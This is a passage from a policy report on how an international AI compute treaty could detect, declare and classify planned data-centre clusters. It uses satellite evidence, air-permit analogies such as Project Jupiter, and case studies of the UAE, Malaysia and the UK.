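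Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual path to their proposed agreement. In one early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. The two countries could add planned sites to these disclosures before agreeing on any limits, which would be an easy way to test whether their declarations matched later satellite images.

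### Finding a site that nobody declared

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure whether they can locate those of 1,000. These judgments concern data centres in general, and a site under construction can be harder to identify.

Epoch AI distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Builders install most of this equipment after the foundations, steel frame, roof and cladding, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. So an analyst who finds a large new shell and has no other information may be unable to tell what it is until a few months before it opens.

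Satellite images are much more useful once somebody knows where to look. The Emirati company Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman. A free image from the day before shows disturbed ground inside the site's perimeter, so the claim was accurate. An image from May, more than five months earlier, already showed two fenced construction yards there, but nobody outside the project had a particular reason to look at them then.

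Later announcements about Ajman were less accurate. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The Federation of American Scientists found that the steel was only nearing completion in August, though it acknowledged that the company may have meant something else by the term. Khazna had first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025. By April it expected to complete the initial phase in December 2026, at least 15 months later.

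That delay could have changed a state's count. If the 100 MW is IT power, the site would exceed Norland's threshold with chips like Abilene's. In October 2024, a treaty with an 18-month horizon would have counted the site if it used the company's date, but not if it used the later one. The treaty body should therefore check declared schedules against images and be able to correct the schedules.

Permits need the same check. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. A treaty body that estimated the site's power from the permits alone would have missed more than half the turbines. Environmental groups commissioned the photographs, which were not part of a regulator's routine inspection.

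Power companies often know about a site's expansion before it is visible. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite image marking an existing 8 MW substation and a future 150 MW one, from which analysts could see how far the site's power supply would grow. Where the state owns the grid, outsiders would have such records only if the government shared them. A site with its own generators might have no grid record at first, although Epoch AI finds that almost all sites eventually connect to the grid.

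Satellite images can't show the chips inside a finished building. Before the roof goes on, they can sometimes show where the racks will go, which allows a rough estimate of capacity. They can also mislead. Epoch AI once mistook one type of cooling unit for another at a Fairwater Wisconsin building and calculated 1.5 GW, a figure it rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside but can house tens of thousands of chips.

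### How much open sources cover

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that the sites in its database hold 46% of all running AI compute (90% interval: 30% to 79%). It compared the chips at those sites with an estimate of total chip sales.

Coverage of planned compute is probably lower, because the database leaves out sites where construction has not started. Epoch AI acknowledges that without permits and similar documents it can't project a site's future as far ahead, especially before construction starts. A treaty would most need declarations for the period before construction.

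The database also depends on leads. Epoch AI learned of Amazon's Mississippi sites from the New York Times, then searched images of Madison County and recognised the buildings. It found Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. These searches worked because someone had narrowed the area to a county or a business park. A treaty body could afford to search more widely, but the Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection of data centres mostly conceptual for now.

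Such leads are scarcer in China. Most sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, even though it includes smaller sites elsewhere to balance its coverage. Only some local governments publish permits online. Chinese substations are often inside ordinary rectangular buildings, which hides one of the three features analysts look for. The 46% estimate is for the whole world, and the figure for China could be far lower.

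China would be in the top tier anyway, but other states that publish little might not be. If a treaty relied on open sources, a country with public permits and a free press would move up as soon as its documents showed a serious project, while a secretive country with an identical project could stay in the lower tier until someone identified the building. The open country could fairly complain about this, and it would have a reason to publish less.

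People who work on a large site, such as architects, electricians, bankers and equipment suppliers, can reveal it earlier than satellite images. The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors and suppliers who report planned violations, including undeclared data centres, and would offer them and their families asylum. Such reports matter most for converted warehouses, where satellites may have no new building to detect.

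The other parties then need a way to investigate suspicions. The draft allows challenge inspections, which require a state to open a site within 24 hours. But an executive council must approve every inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, while Norland could not. If a tiered treaty gave the largest states this veto, the parties could check only the smaller states' declarations.

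### What a usable declaration contains

The host state should file its first declaration within two weeks of the developer's first dated act, such as a permit application or a construction contract, however far away the opening date is. It should then update the declaration every quarter, if only to confirm that nothing has changed, until the site is complete or the developer abandons it. A state with no planned sites above the reporting threshold should confirm that too. This closes the gap in BIS's rule, under which a first-time builder could file nothing.

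Each declaration needs enough detail for someone else to test it:

| Item | What the state declares | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates and site boundary | Satellite images |
| Companies | Developer, chip owner and expected users, with their home countries | Declarations by those countries |
| Power | IT power of each phase, grid connection and on-site generators | Power contracts, substations, air permits |
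| Compute | Chip type and number, or a maximum in H100-equivalents at a fixed precision without sparsity | Suppliers' declarations, later a count on site |
| Network | Links within the site and to other sites | Design documents, later inspection |
| Building | Floor plans, cooling type and any existing building to be converted | Images during construction |
| Schedule | Expected dates for foundations, roof, power, chips and first operation of each phase | Images, delivery records |
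| Commitment | Permits, land, power and financing already secured, with dates | Copies of the documents |
| Alternatives | Other sites, at home or abroad, proposed for the same cluster | The developer's other applications |
| Changes | Delays, expansions, cancellations and new users since the last filing | Earlier declarations |

The treaty body would have to keep much of what states report confidential. Floor plans and exact coordinates could help an attacker, as in the Iranian case. The treaty body could tell the other parties each site's country, capacity and expected dates, and leave the rest with a small group of inspectors.

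Norland might not be able to complete every row at first, because its developer might not have chosen the chips or found a tenant. Norland should then enter "undecided", and the treaty body would assume the most efficient chips available until Norland declared a lower maximum. If customs records later showed that the developer had ordered the chips before Norland filed this answer, the other parties would have evidence that the declaration was false.

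## What a state owes before the cluster exists

Declaring a planned cluster is a small burden on a state, even if the developer later drops the project. Inspections, disclosure and the laws needed to support them are a much larger one. A treaty therefore has to set how likely a cluster must be before its host state owes each duty. That threshold depends on how harmful it would be to impose the duty for a cluster that is never built, or to delay it for one that is.

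### Who pays for a wrong forecast

Suppose Norland enters the upper tier and the new site never opens. Norland will have set up an inspection authority for nothing and shown foreign officials how companies use its 30,000 existing chips. Some of those companies may have moved to a country where they don't have to report their training runs, and investors may have avoided Norland for the same reason. The other parties will have lost only some inspectors' time.

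If Norland stays in the lower tier and the site does open, the other parties bear most of the risk. Norland owes them a yearly return while 200,000 new chips are running. Running chips count under any rule, so Norland would eventually move to the upper tier, but in the example treaty that tier's duties then take nine months to come into force. The site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week, or almost 40 such runs in those nine months.

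KANW's *Hearing for Project Jupiter data center's air quality permit application rescheduled* (2026) reports one estimate of what delay can cost a developer. A lawyer for the company behind the power plant at Project Jupiter, the Oracle campus in New Mexico, said her client would lose $325 million a month from November. She was arguing for an earlier hearing, so she had a reason to choose a high figure. Her figure is about 0.2% of the $165 billion bond proposed for the project. At the same rate, a delay at Norland's $6 billion site would cost about $12 million a month. The treaty can avoid most of this cost if none of its early duties stops construction.

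### The probability rule

Let *p* be the probability that the planned cluster will take the state over the threshold. C1 is the cost of imposing a duty on a state that turns out not to need it, and C2 is the cost of not having the duty in place when the cluster opens. If the parties impose the duty, their expected loss is (1 − *p*) × C1. If they don't, it is *p* × C2. They should impose it when

*p* × C2 > (1 − *p*) × C1

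which is the same as

*p* > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the parties should act when the probability exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. The basic clause's "more likely than not" standard therefore suits only duties for which the two harms are equal.

For Norland, *p* is the probability that at least 70,000 of the 200,000 planned chips will run, because 70,000 is enough to reach the threshold. That probability is higher than the probability that the developer finishes the whole site.

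Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the parties don't have to agree on sums of money, but they would still argue about the ratio. Norland would bear C1 and has a reason to exaggerate the burden of inspections, while its neighbours have a reason to exaggerate the danger of a miss. If Norland put the cost of a miss at four times C1 and a neighbour put it at 19 times, their thresholds would be 20% and 5%. A project with land, permits and power probably exceeds both, so the disagreement would matter mainly for projects at an earlier stage.

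C2 includes only the harm that the duty would have prevented. Admitting inspectors some months earlier reduces the risk of a dangerous training run by some amount, and the parties should compare that reduction with C1. This holds even for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Counting the whole catastrophe would make C2 practically unlimited and the threshold close to zero, so any press release would put a state in the upper tier.

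Because each duty has its own costs, each has its own threshold. The costs in this example are invented:

| Duty | C1 | C2 | Impose above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Design information and visits | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Full upper tier | 60 | 60 | 50% |

Notification has the lowest threshold because it takes only a few weeks of paperwork and the other parties can't prepare anything else without it. The full tier prevents more harm than the visits do, but it costs six times as much if the forecast is wrong.

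The formula leaves out the value of waiting for better evidence. If a duty takes nine months to bring into force and the site is two years from opening, the parties can wait up to 15 months to decide, when they will know more. They should apply each threshold shortly before the last date on which they could decide and still have the duty in force when the site opens, with some margin in case the developer finishes early. On the more pessimistic forecasts, about a quarter of announced capacity gets built, which already exceeds the 20% threshold for visits. But Norland's new site is only a field in March, so inspectors lose nothing by waiting.

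The treaty text should still name milestones rather than probabilities. Finke, writing about conditions for relaxing limits on AI, notes that conditions that track the real risk are usually harder to verify. The parties can use the formula to choose the milestones, and revise them once they have records of how many projects that passed each one eventually opened.

### A schedule of duties

Combined with the milestones recommended earlier, the rule gives this schedule:

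| Stage | Begins when | What the state owes |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer takes its first dated step, such as a permit application | A declaration, with quarterly updates |
| Provisional status | The project has land, permits and secured power, or construction starts before power is secured | Design information, a few visits during construction, and any laws still missing |
| Full tier | Foundations or a frame are visible and power is secured | Regular inspections, monitoring equipment, and reports of every large training run |

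During provisional status, inspectors could visit once before the builders close the walls and once when the power equipment arrives. They would record how many racks the halls can hold and how much power and cooling each hall will have. Rack space, power and cooling limit how many chips the site could run, so inspectors would need these figures later to check a declared maximum.

When Norland graduates, the new site will have no chips, so the reporting duty would apply at first to the 30,000 chips Norland already has. This is a real burden on their operators, but it also lets Norland's new authority practise before the large site opens.

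To protect the other parties if the preparations fall behind, a further rule could let the developer build as fast as it likes but bar it from switching on the new chips until the upper tier's duties are in force. US air regulators have a similar approach. According to National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026), guidance from July 2026 would let an authority approve a plant in a polluted area before its owner has secured the required emission cuts elsewhere, as long as the permit bans operation until then.

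Such a ban would shift the burden of a late classification to the developer, which would have to leave expensive chips idle and would therefore have a strong reason to give notice early. A state could ignore the ban, but the other parties would then only have to show that the chips were running, which is much easier than showing what they were computing.

### What ends provisional status

Provisional status usually ends when the state graduates. After that, the state's place in the upper tier still rests on a forecast until the new chips run, so the ways back to the lower tier have to stay open until then:

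| Event | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Chips draw power | The state is in the upper tier on the basis of installed chips |
| Cancellation | The developer gives up its permits or power contract | The state returns to the lower tier after a final visit |
| Shrinkage | A smaller permit or power connection, or an enforceable cap | The state returns if its total is now below the threshold |
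| Lapsed date | The site has not opened 12 months after the declared date, and work has stopped | The state returns unless it shows that work will resume |

The choice of 12 months is a judgment. Many projects run late, so a shorter period would release states whose projects were only delayed. A much longer one would hold states to duties for sites that nobody was building.

Project Jupiter would be a hard case for the last row. Its buildings are up but have no power, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). They may not get any until 2029. If provisional status lapsed at the end of 2027, a year after the scheduled opening, the host would have no duties for empty halls that could take chips as soon as power arrived. A finished shell should therefore keep provisional status in force, but with lighter duties, perhaps one visit a year. The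 host could end these duties by removing the power equipment or letting inspectors seal the halls.

Developers sometimes return to projects they have dropped. Until September 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could treat some idled plants as new sources of pollution when they restarted and require a new permit. Now, according to National Law Review, a restart needs such a permit only if it comes with a major modification. The older policy suits a treaty better, so a resumed project would need a new declaration and would enter the schedule at whatever stage its evidence supported.

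If the site is never built, inspectors should return the floor plans, and the other parties should repay the state's documented costs. Repayment moves the cost of a false alarm from the state harmed by the wrong forecast to the states that wanted the warning. The total cost stays the same, so the probability rule doesn't change. A state that filed a false declaration should get nothing.

### Classifying plants by what they could emit

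American air-pollution law already sorts unbuilt plants into tiers. A company needs a permit before it builds, and a "major" source of pollution faces stricter requirements than a minor one. Regulators classify the plant by its potential to emit, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Section 204.560 Potential to Emit* defines as the most the plant could emit under its physical and operational design. Counting planned chips at their peak capacity follows the same logic.

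An owner who doesn't expect to run the plant at full capacity can accept a limit, such as one on its operating hours or fuel. The limit counts as part of the design if a regulator can enforce it. A plant that stays below the threshold only because of such a limit is called a synthetic minor source. For a cluster, the equivalent is a declared maximum number of chips.

American courts and regulators have had to decide which permit limits to trust. In 1988 a federal judge in Colorado, Alfred Arraj, ruled on permits that capped Louisiana-Pacific's emissions at 78 tons of carbon monoxide and 101.5 tons of volatile organic compounds a year. As the EPA recounts, he held that limits on hours or materials could lower a plant's potential to emit, but a blanket cap on emissions could not. A blanket cap states only the result the owner promises, while a regulator can check limits on hours or materials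 by finding out whether the plant ran at night or how much fuel it bought.

EPA's *Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting* (1989) also covers "sham" limits, which are permit conditions that do not reflect how the owner plans to run the plant. A permit with such conditions is void from the start, so an owner can't accept a low limit to get quick approval while planning to run the plant much harder.

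By this standard, a promise from Norland to stay below 100,000 chips would count for little. A power connection that can supply only 70,000 new chips, or halls with rack space for only that many, would count for much more. Inspectors could check both during construction.

### The New Mexico filings

Project Jupiter's original plan had two gas-fired power plants, East and West. In November 2025 its developer, Acoma, applied for a separate air permit for each. The line for a major source was 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The New Mexico Environment Department objected to both applications on 17 December, in its *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2025) for East and its *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10734* (2025) for West. The figures, in tons of nitrogen oxides a year, were:

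| Plant | Potential to emit | Cap requested | Margin below 250 | Cap after refiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 521 | 248.90 | 1.10 | 245.0 |
| West | 388 | 249.97 | 0.03 | 245.0 |
| Both | 909 | 498.87 | | 490.0 |

The department wrote that limits so close to the threshold were "not practically enforceable". It added that emissions at the requested caps would affect the air as much as 250 tons would, and that each plant was near another of about the same output. It told Acoma to propose lower caps or apply for major-source permits. Critics said the developers appeared to be evading the rules for major sources, according to KANW's *NMED says data center Project Jupiter's air quality applications 'incomplete'* (2025).

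Speed gave Acoma another reason to stay below the line. Once an application is complete, the department has 90 days to decide on a synthetic minor permit and 180 days on a major one. According to S&P Global, data centres and their energy suppliers often use minor-source permits, which are quicker to get.

Acoma then lowered both caps to 245 tons, 2% below the limit. In its *Legal Notice and Preliminary Determination for an Air Quality Permit* for East, the New Mexico Environment Department classified the plant as a minor source and said it intended to issue a permit by 22 April 2026. It published a matching notice for West. The department expected to limit operating hours and production as well as emissions, and all the turbines were to have continuous monitors for nitrogen oxides. These conditions answered part of the objection about enforcement. But both plants would still have counted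 as minor sources, even though they would serve one campus and their combined caps were almost twice the limit.

The department never made a final decision on these caps. In March it postponed the decision to July and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments and Acoma's plan to amend the applications. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Oracle withdrew the applications on 27 April. Oracle applied to use fuel cells instead, with expected emissions of about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

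In October Oracle said it would cut the power plant's greenhouse gas emissions by 35%, from about 8.8 million tons a year to 5.7 million, according to KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). The changes included another cap, an enforceable limit on the fuel cells' output, and left the planned computing capacity unchanged, according to Ashraf, in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*. KRWG reports that the site would use 1,600 MW of its 2,462 MW capacity. The unused 862 MW is also 35% of the total, which suggests that nearly all of the cut would come from leaving equipment idle. Opponents have asked why the company would build the extra capacity at all.

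A compute cap would raise the same question. Norland could build halls for 200,000 chips but promise to install only 69,900, for a national total of 99,900. Its developer could then install the rest within months, as Oracle did with the first building at Abilene. If the halls had power for only 69,900 chips, the developer would first have to enlarge the power supply.

The margin below the line should be larger than the error in the measurement. If inspectors count every chip on arrival, the 2% margin New Mexico was ready to accept might be enough, and Norland could have up to 98,000 chips. If outsiders have to estimate the number from the site's power, 2% is far too little. Epoch AI's power estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4. Even if the other parties knew which chips were inside, they would need an estimate of about 71,000 or less to be fairly sure the true total was below 100,000.

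The analogy is weaker for breaches. A power plant that exceeds its limit for a week can still meet its annual cap by running less for the rest of the year, but a cluster may have finished a prohibited training run in that week, and nobody can take back a model that its owner has already copied. US air law can also punish offenders through the courts, as in 2026, when a federal court in Michigan imposed a $100 million penalty in a case about a coke plant and held affiliated companies liable as well as the owner. A treaty body would rarely have such power over a state. Its best sanction may be to move a state that breaks a cap into the upper tier at once and refuse it another cap for some years.

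### How states and companies would respond

Finke expects AI companies to work hard to satisfy the condition for lifting a limit, whatever its purpose. They and their host governments would work just as hard to avoid a trigger that brought heavier duties.

The simplest way to avoid the early duties is to hide the plan. Suppose the duties would cost Norland 10 units and the other parties have a 50% chance of finding an undeclared site. To deter hiding, the penalty must exceed 20 units, because a 50% chance of a 20-unit penalty is an expected loss of 10. If the chance of detection were 90%, the penalty would only need to exceed about 11 units. One suitable penalty is to deny provisional status to a state caught with an undeclared site, so that it goes straight to the full tier and gets no refunds.

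A developer could also delay its public announcement, but this would gain it little if the notification duty began with a permit application or a contract. Constant revision is harder to prevent. Project Jupiter's developers changed the design of their fuel cell plant less than two months before the planned hearing, and the department's lawyers called the application "not ready for primetime". In November both sides asked to postpone the hearing. If a host state could suspend its duties by revising a declaration, it might keep revising indefinitely to avoid them. The last complete declaration should therefore stay in force until inspectors have checked the new one.

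Some developers would size their projects just under the threshold, as Acoma did, or split them into smaller sites. They gain most from this when duties increase sharply at a single threshold. If inspectors visited a state with 95,000 chips almost as often as one with 105,000, developers would gain little by staying below 100,000. The staged duties also reduce the incentive, because a state that crossed the threshold would already have done part of the work.

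Others would rush to finish. In New Mexico the power plant needs an air permit before construction, but the data centre buildings don't, so Oracle went ahead with them. The developer could then point to the cost of empty halls when it pressed for a quick decision. In May the EPA (2026) proposed letting companies build more parts that emit nothing, such as some cement pads and wiring, before they have a major-source permit. Under a treaty, a state could similarly present a nearly finished site and complain about the cost of waiting for inspectors. The parties should agree in advance that money already spent is no reason to lift a ban on operation.

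A government might overstate its plans for prestige or to attract investors. If the upper tier came with a vote on the treaty's council or better access to chips, a government could announce an enormous campus to get in. Such benefits should therefore depend on installed chips, not planned ones. Rivals could also exaggerate a state's plans to get inspectors sent there. They should have to produce a dated document or an image, and the state should have a chance to answer before its status changes.

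A developer may respond in some of these ways in good faith, because it may be unsure how large a site will be and its first estimate may be wrong. The EPA's policy is generally not to "second-guess" an owner's forecast of how much a change to an existing plant will add to emissions. That might be tolerable where one government can inspect the plant and take its owner to court. The parties to a treaty have weaker remedies, so they would have to examine each forecast.

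### The objection from latecomers

A country without large clusters could object that the rule is unfair. The United States built its largest sites with no treaty inspectors present, and its companies trained their models there. Norland would have to admit inspectors before its new site had any chips. If the treaty set its threshold relative to the largest existing cluster, the size of the clusters the leading countries built would also determine how much compute made another state suspect.

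Only a state near the threshold can face upper-tier duties for a cluster that never opens. No plausible forecast could put the United States in the wrong tier, because its installed chips exceed the threshold many times over. The latecomers would therefore bear nearly all of C1, while every party, including the leaders, would benefit from avoiding a miss. The burden would also be heavier for a small state that had to create an inspection authority than for a state with a large export control office.

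The first reply is that the leaders would be in the upper tier from the day the treaty took effect, with no exemption for their existing clusters. Norland would therefore face only duties that the United States and China already had. This reply fails if the leaders can veto inspections of their own sites, or if they phase in their own duties more slowly than they let newcomers do.

The early duties should apply to sites as well as states. The United States would then have to provide design information and allow construction visits for the next nine buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin, just as Norland would for its first large site. The American buildings would not change any state's tier, but they would add far more compute than Norland's site.

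Refunds for false alarms would reduce the remaining unfairness, especially if the parties paid for them in proportion to their installed compute. An absolute threshold would stop the leading states from setting the standard by what they build. A cluster of 200,000 chips completes a dangerous run equally fast in any country, which is a good reason to require the same inspections everywhere.

None of this gives latecomers the models and training experience that the leaders gained before the treaty and would keep. Norland could reasonably ask for something in return, such as secure access to chips or help setting up its new authority.

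The other parties have a practical reason to agree. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and they may also refuse to join one. If Norland stayed out of the treaty, it would owe no notification, and the other parties would have to rely on satellite images and leaks. They should include that risk in C1 when they decide how early the burdensome duties begin.

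## Three countries tested against five trigger rules

The tiers of the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and the United Kingdom could depend on a forecast. Since 2021, companies have planned enough compute in each country to cross a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents. As of early December 2026, the Malaysian site is running, the Emirati one is due to open, and the largest British one has lost its power supply and its only announced customer.

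The test below counts one project per country, except in Britain, where it counts a group of sites that the developer Nscale announced together. It leaves out each country's other chips because there is no public national total for any of the three. Lead time runs to the date the project takes the country over the threshold, since the first hall of a phased site may be too small to do so.

| | UAE: Stargate UAE | Malaysia: DayOne Nusajaya | UK: Nscale and Stargate UK |
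|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | May 2025 | Not found for the AI buildings | January and September 2025 |
| Claimed size | 1 GW | Not found | Up to 45,000 chips, then up to 58,640 |
| Permit | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| First visible work | 9 June 2025 | 1 June 2023 | None known by March 2026 |
| Chip licence | October and November 2025 | Not found | Not found |
| First delivery | By 9 May 2026 | Not found | Not found |
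| First operation | Not confirmed | By 31 December 2024 | None known |
| H100-equivalents running in late 2026 | 0 on 23 November | 584,000 | None known |

The permit rule remains untested because the permit dates are missing. A permit might be weak evidence in the UAE anyway. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), state-backed entities there plan power plants, transmission and much of the demand together, so one part of the state would be approving another's work.

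### The UAE, worked in full

OpenAI and its partners, including the Emirati AI company G42, announced Stargate UAE in May 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 22 May that the plan was for a 1 GW cluster on a campus meant to reach 5 GW. At Stargate Abilene's ratio of compute to power, 1 GW is about 1.24 million H100-equivalents, so the plan triggers the announcement rule immediately. The article also cites a Reuters figure of about 100,000 chips, which would be 250,000 H100-equivalents at 2.5 per chip. That total fits the first 200 MW phase better than the full gigawatt, but it is also above the threshold.

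The construction rule fires less than three weeks later. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* dates land clearing for the first two buildings to 9 June 2025 and estimates that they will hold 253,000 H100-equivalents. These two buildings alone are enough to cross the threshold. Epoch AI doesn't expect the rest of the gigawatt until January 2028.

The licence rule takes more arithmetic because the approvals came in parts. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported in October that Washington had approved several billion dollars' worth of chips for American customers, including Oracle, to use in the UAE. The number of chips is not public. The US Department of Commerce then approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for G42, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce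 Department* (2025) dates this approval to 19 November.

35,000 × 2.5 = 87,500 H100-equivalents

G42's licence alone therefore leaves the country 12,500 short of the threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, making up the shortfall would take about 10 MW and $260 million of equipment, a small part of what Washington had approved in October. The two approvals together almost certainly took the country over the threshold by 19 November, and October's may have done so alone. Humain, a Saudi company, got the same allowance as G42, and that allowance alone would have left Saudi Arabia in the lower tier.

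The first chips had reached the UAE by 9 May 2026, when its ambassador to Washington mentioned them in a speech (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). He didn't say how many had arrived or name a site. His remark doesn't change the result, because the licences had already triggered the rule.

On the public record, the operation rule has not been triggered. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (December 2025) reported a promise that 200 MW would be ready in that quarter. In February, a contractor said that the structures were up and the mechanical and electrical work was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. If the roofs were finished by then, Epoch AI's usual allowance of 150 days would have put the opening in July. But The National wrote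 in late October that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed, and Epoch AI still showed no running chips on 23 November.

Epoch AI now gives 1 December 2026 as the opening date for both buildings. Its latest satellite image is from November 2025, and the forecast relies on a comparison with Khazna's delayed data centre in Ajman. If the date was right, the warning from each rule was:

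| Rule | Fired | Lead time to 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 22 May 2025 | 18 months |
| Visible construction | 9 June 2025 | Just under 18 months |
| Chip licence | 19 November 2025 at the latest | 12 months |
| Operation | Not confirmed | None |

All three forward-looking rules with a date would have given a well-prepared state the nine months it needs. Only the announcement would have given 18 months, with nine days to spare.

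The sources also give different sizes for the first phase. Officials give 500 MW in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), while the developer, the contractor and Epoch AI all give 200 MW for the part due this year. The UAE crosses the threshold with either figure.

If a treaty covered all the chips in the country, the UAE might have moved up even earlier. Khazna's Ajman site may be large enough on its own to trigger the move, and the company announced the site's groundbreaking in October 2024, seven months before Stargate UAE was announced. The UAE could then have spent more than two years in the upper tier before either site opened.

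### Malaysia, where the documents are missing

DayOne, a Singapore company that builds and rents out data centres, bought land at Nusajaya Tech Park in Johor in 2021, according to DayOne's *About us*. A treaty could hardly have counted that purchase as planned AI compute. Nvidia had not yet released the H100, and Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* excludes the first three buildings from its count because reports describe only the second phase as suitable for large-scale AI. The record has no dated announcement of how much compute that phase would hold.

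Epoch AI dates the land clearing to 1 June 2023. It estimates 34,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2024, 282,000 on 22 January 2026 and 584,000 on 2 October 2026. The site therefore crossed the threshold between the first two dates. Malaysia may have crossed it sooner through other sites, because Johor has several large campuses. Fortune (2025) describes a 150 MW campus there whose first phase opened in 2024.

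DayOne's own figures give the January estimate some support. Its *Johor, Malaysia Data Center* lists 390 MW in service at its two Johor campuses. Subtracting Epoch AI's 240 MW for the AI buildings and 69.5 MW for the first phase would leave about 80 MW for the other campus. The October figure is less certain because Epoch AI saw four nearly complete buildings in the spring and assumed they would need six more months to reach full capacity.

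If a treaty had counted the whole campus when the land was cleared, Malaysia would have moved to the higher tier up to 32 months before it crossed the threshold. But an observer in June 2023 would have seen only a cleared field next to ordinary data centres, with no public figure for the campus's final size. The first two buildings were too small to trigger a realistic construction rule, which would have applied only when work began on the next four. The record has no start date for those four.

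DayOne's usual building speed gives a rough date for the start of construction. Its first phase took no more than 14 months, according to a DayOne release, and DayOne (2026) now claims eight to 12 months for projects in Southeast Asia. At those speeds, work on the four buildings would have begun between November 2024 and May 2025, giving eight to 14 months of warning. Baxtel's *DayOne* lists one building on the campus that was started in 2024 and in service by the second quarter of 2025, which is consistent with this estimate. Eight months is a month too short even for a state that already has its laws in place.

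The licence rule would probably have missed the site. Until the November 2026 rule added Malaysia, exporters to the country generally needed a US licence only if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country (Legal 500). When Malaysia was added, the site had already been at its full estimated size for seven weeks. Malaysia had introduced its own permits for American AI chips in July 2025 (Wong, in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*), so its government may know when later chips arrived, but the public record contains no deliveries to Nusajaya.

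### Britain's announced chips

In January 2025 Nscale, then less than a year old, promised a 50 MW site at Loughton in Essex. Capacity Media's *Nscale to invest £2bn in UK data centres for AI computing expansion* reported that the site would open in the last quarter of 2026 and hold up to 45,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. In September Nscale (2025) announced a larger package with Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, with 23,040 chips planned for Loughton, up to 31,000 for a project called Stargate UK, and 4,600 for a cloud service run with Nvidia.

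At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the planned total rose and then fell:

| Date | Chips counted | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 45,000 at Loughton | 112,500 |
| September 2025 | All 58,640 | 146,600 |
| April 2026, without Stargate UK | 27,640 | 69,100 |
| October 2026, also without Loughton | 4,600 | 11,500 |

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026)). In October the press reported that the local grid company could not supply Loughton with enough power until the early to mid-2030s. ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply* reports that Microsoft, the only announced customer, withdrew. Nscale says it remains committed to the site and is looking for other sources of power.

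An announcement rule would have moved Britain to the upper tier in January 2025, and the forecast now looks wrong. If OpenAI's pause had counted as a cancellation, Britain would have returned to the lower tier after about 15 months. But OpenAI said it was still exploring the project, so a treaty that required a formal cancellation would still have Britain in the upper tier.

The false alarm came from counting maximum sizes as commitments. The first 50 MW at Loughton could hold about 62,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio, and the 45,000 chips announced in January would have needed about 90 MW, the capacity Nscale hoped to expand to. In September OpenAI committed only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips, which might grow to 31,000. If the treaty had counted only the first phase at Loughton and left out the chips OpenAI had not committed to take, Britain would have stayed below the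 threshold on both dates. The UAE would still have graduated in May 2025, because its first phase was large enough.

The construction rule didn't lead to this mistake, because the site was still a scaffolding yard in March 2026, seven months before the quarter in which Loughton was originally due to open, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*. A permit rule might have failed if it relied on approval to build, which wouldn't have shown whether the site had grid power. Loughton lacked that power, and in June, 315 data centres in Britain were waiting for a grid connection, with a combined demand of 73 GW.

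Britain may still have crossed the threshold through other projects. In autumn 2025, a teaser in Computer Weekly's *Nscale founding director exits AI infrastructure provider* mentioned about 120,000 chips due for deployment in the country within 12 months. If all of them were GB300s, they could amount to 300,000 H100-equivalents, but there is no public count of how many arrived.

### How the rules compare

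In this table a forecast is "right" if the country has crossed the threshold, "early" if the project continues but nobody has confirmed the crossing, and "wrong" if the plan has stalled.

| Rule | UAE | Malaysia | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | May 2025; 18 months; early | No date to test | January 2025; 20–23 months on Nscale's schedule; wrong |
| Permit | No date to test | No date to test | No date to test |
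| Visible construction | June 2025; just under 18 months; early | June 2023 if the whole campus counts, up to 32 months; otherwise about 8–14 months; right | Not fired; no false alarm |
| Chip licence or delivery | By 19 November 2025; 12 months; early | No public record | Not fired on the public record |
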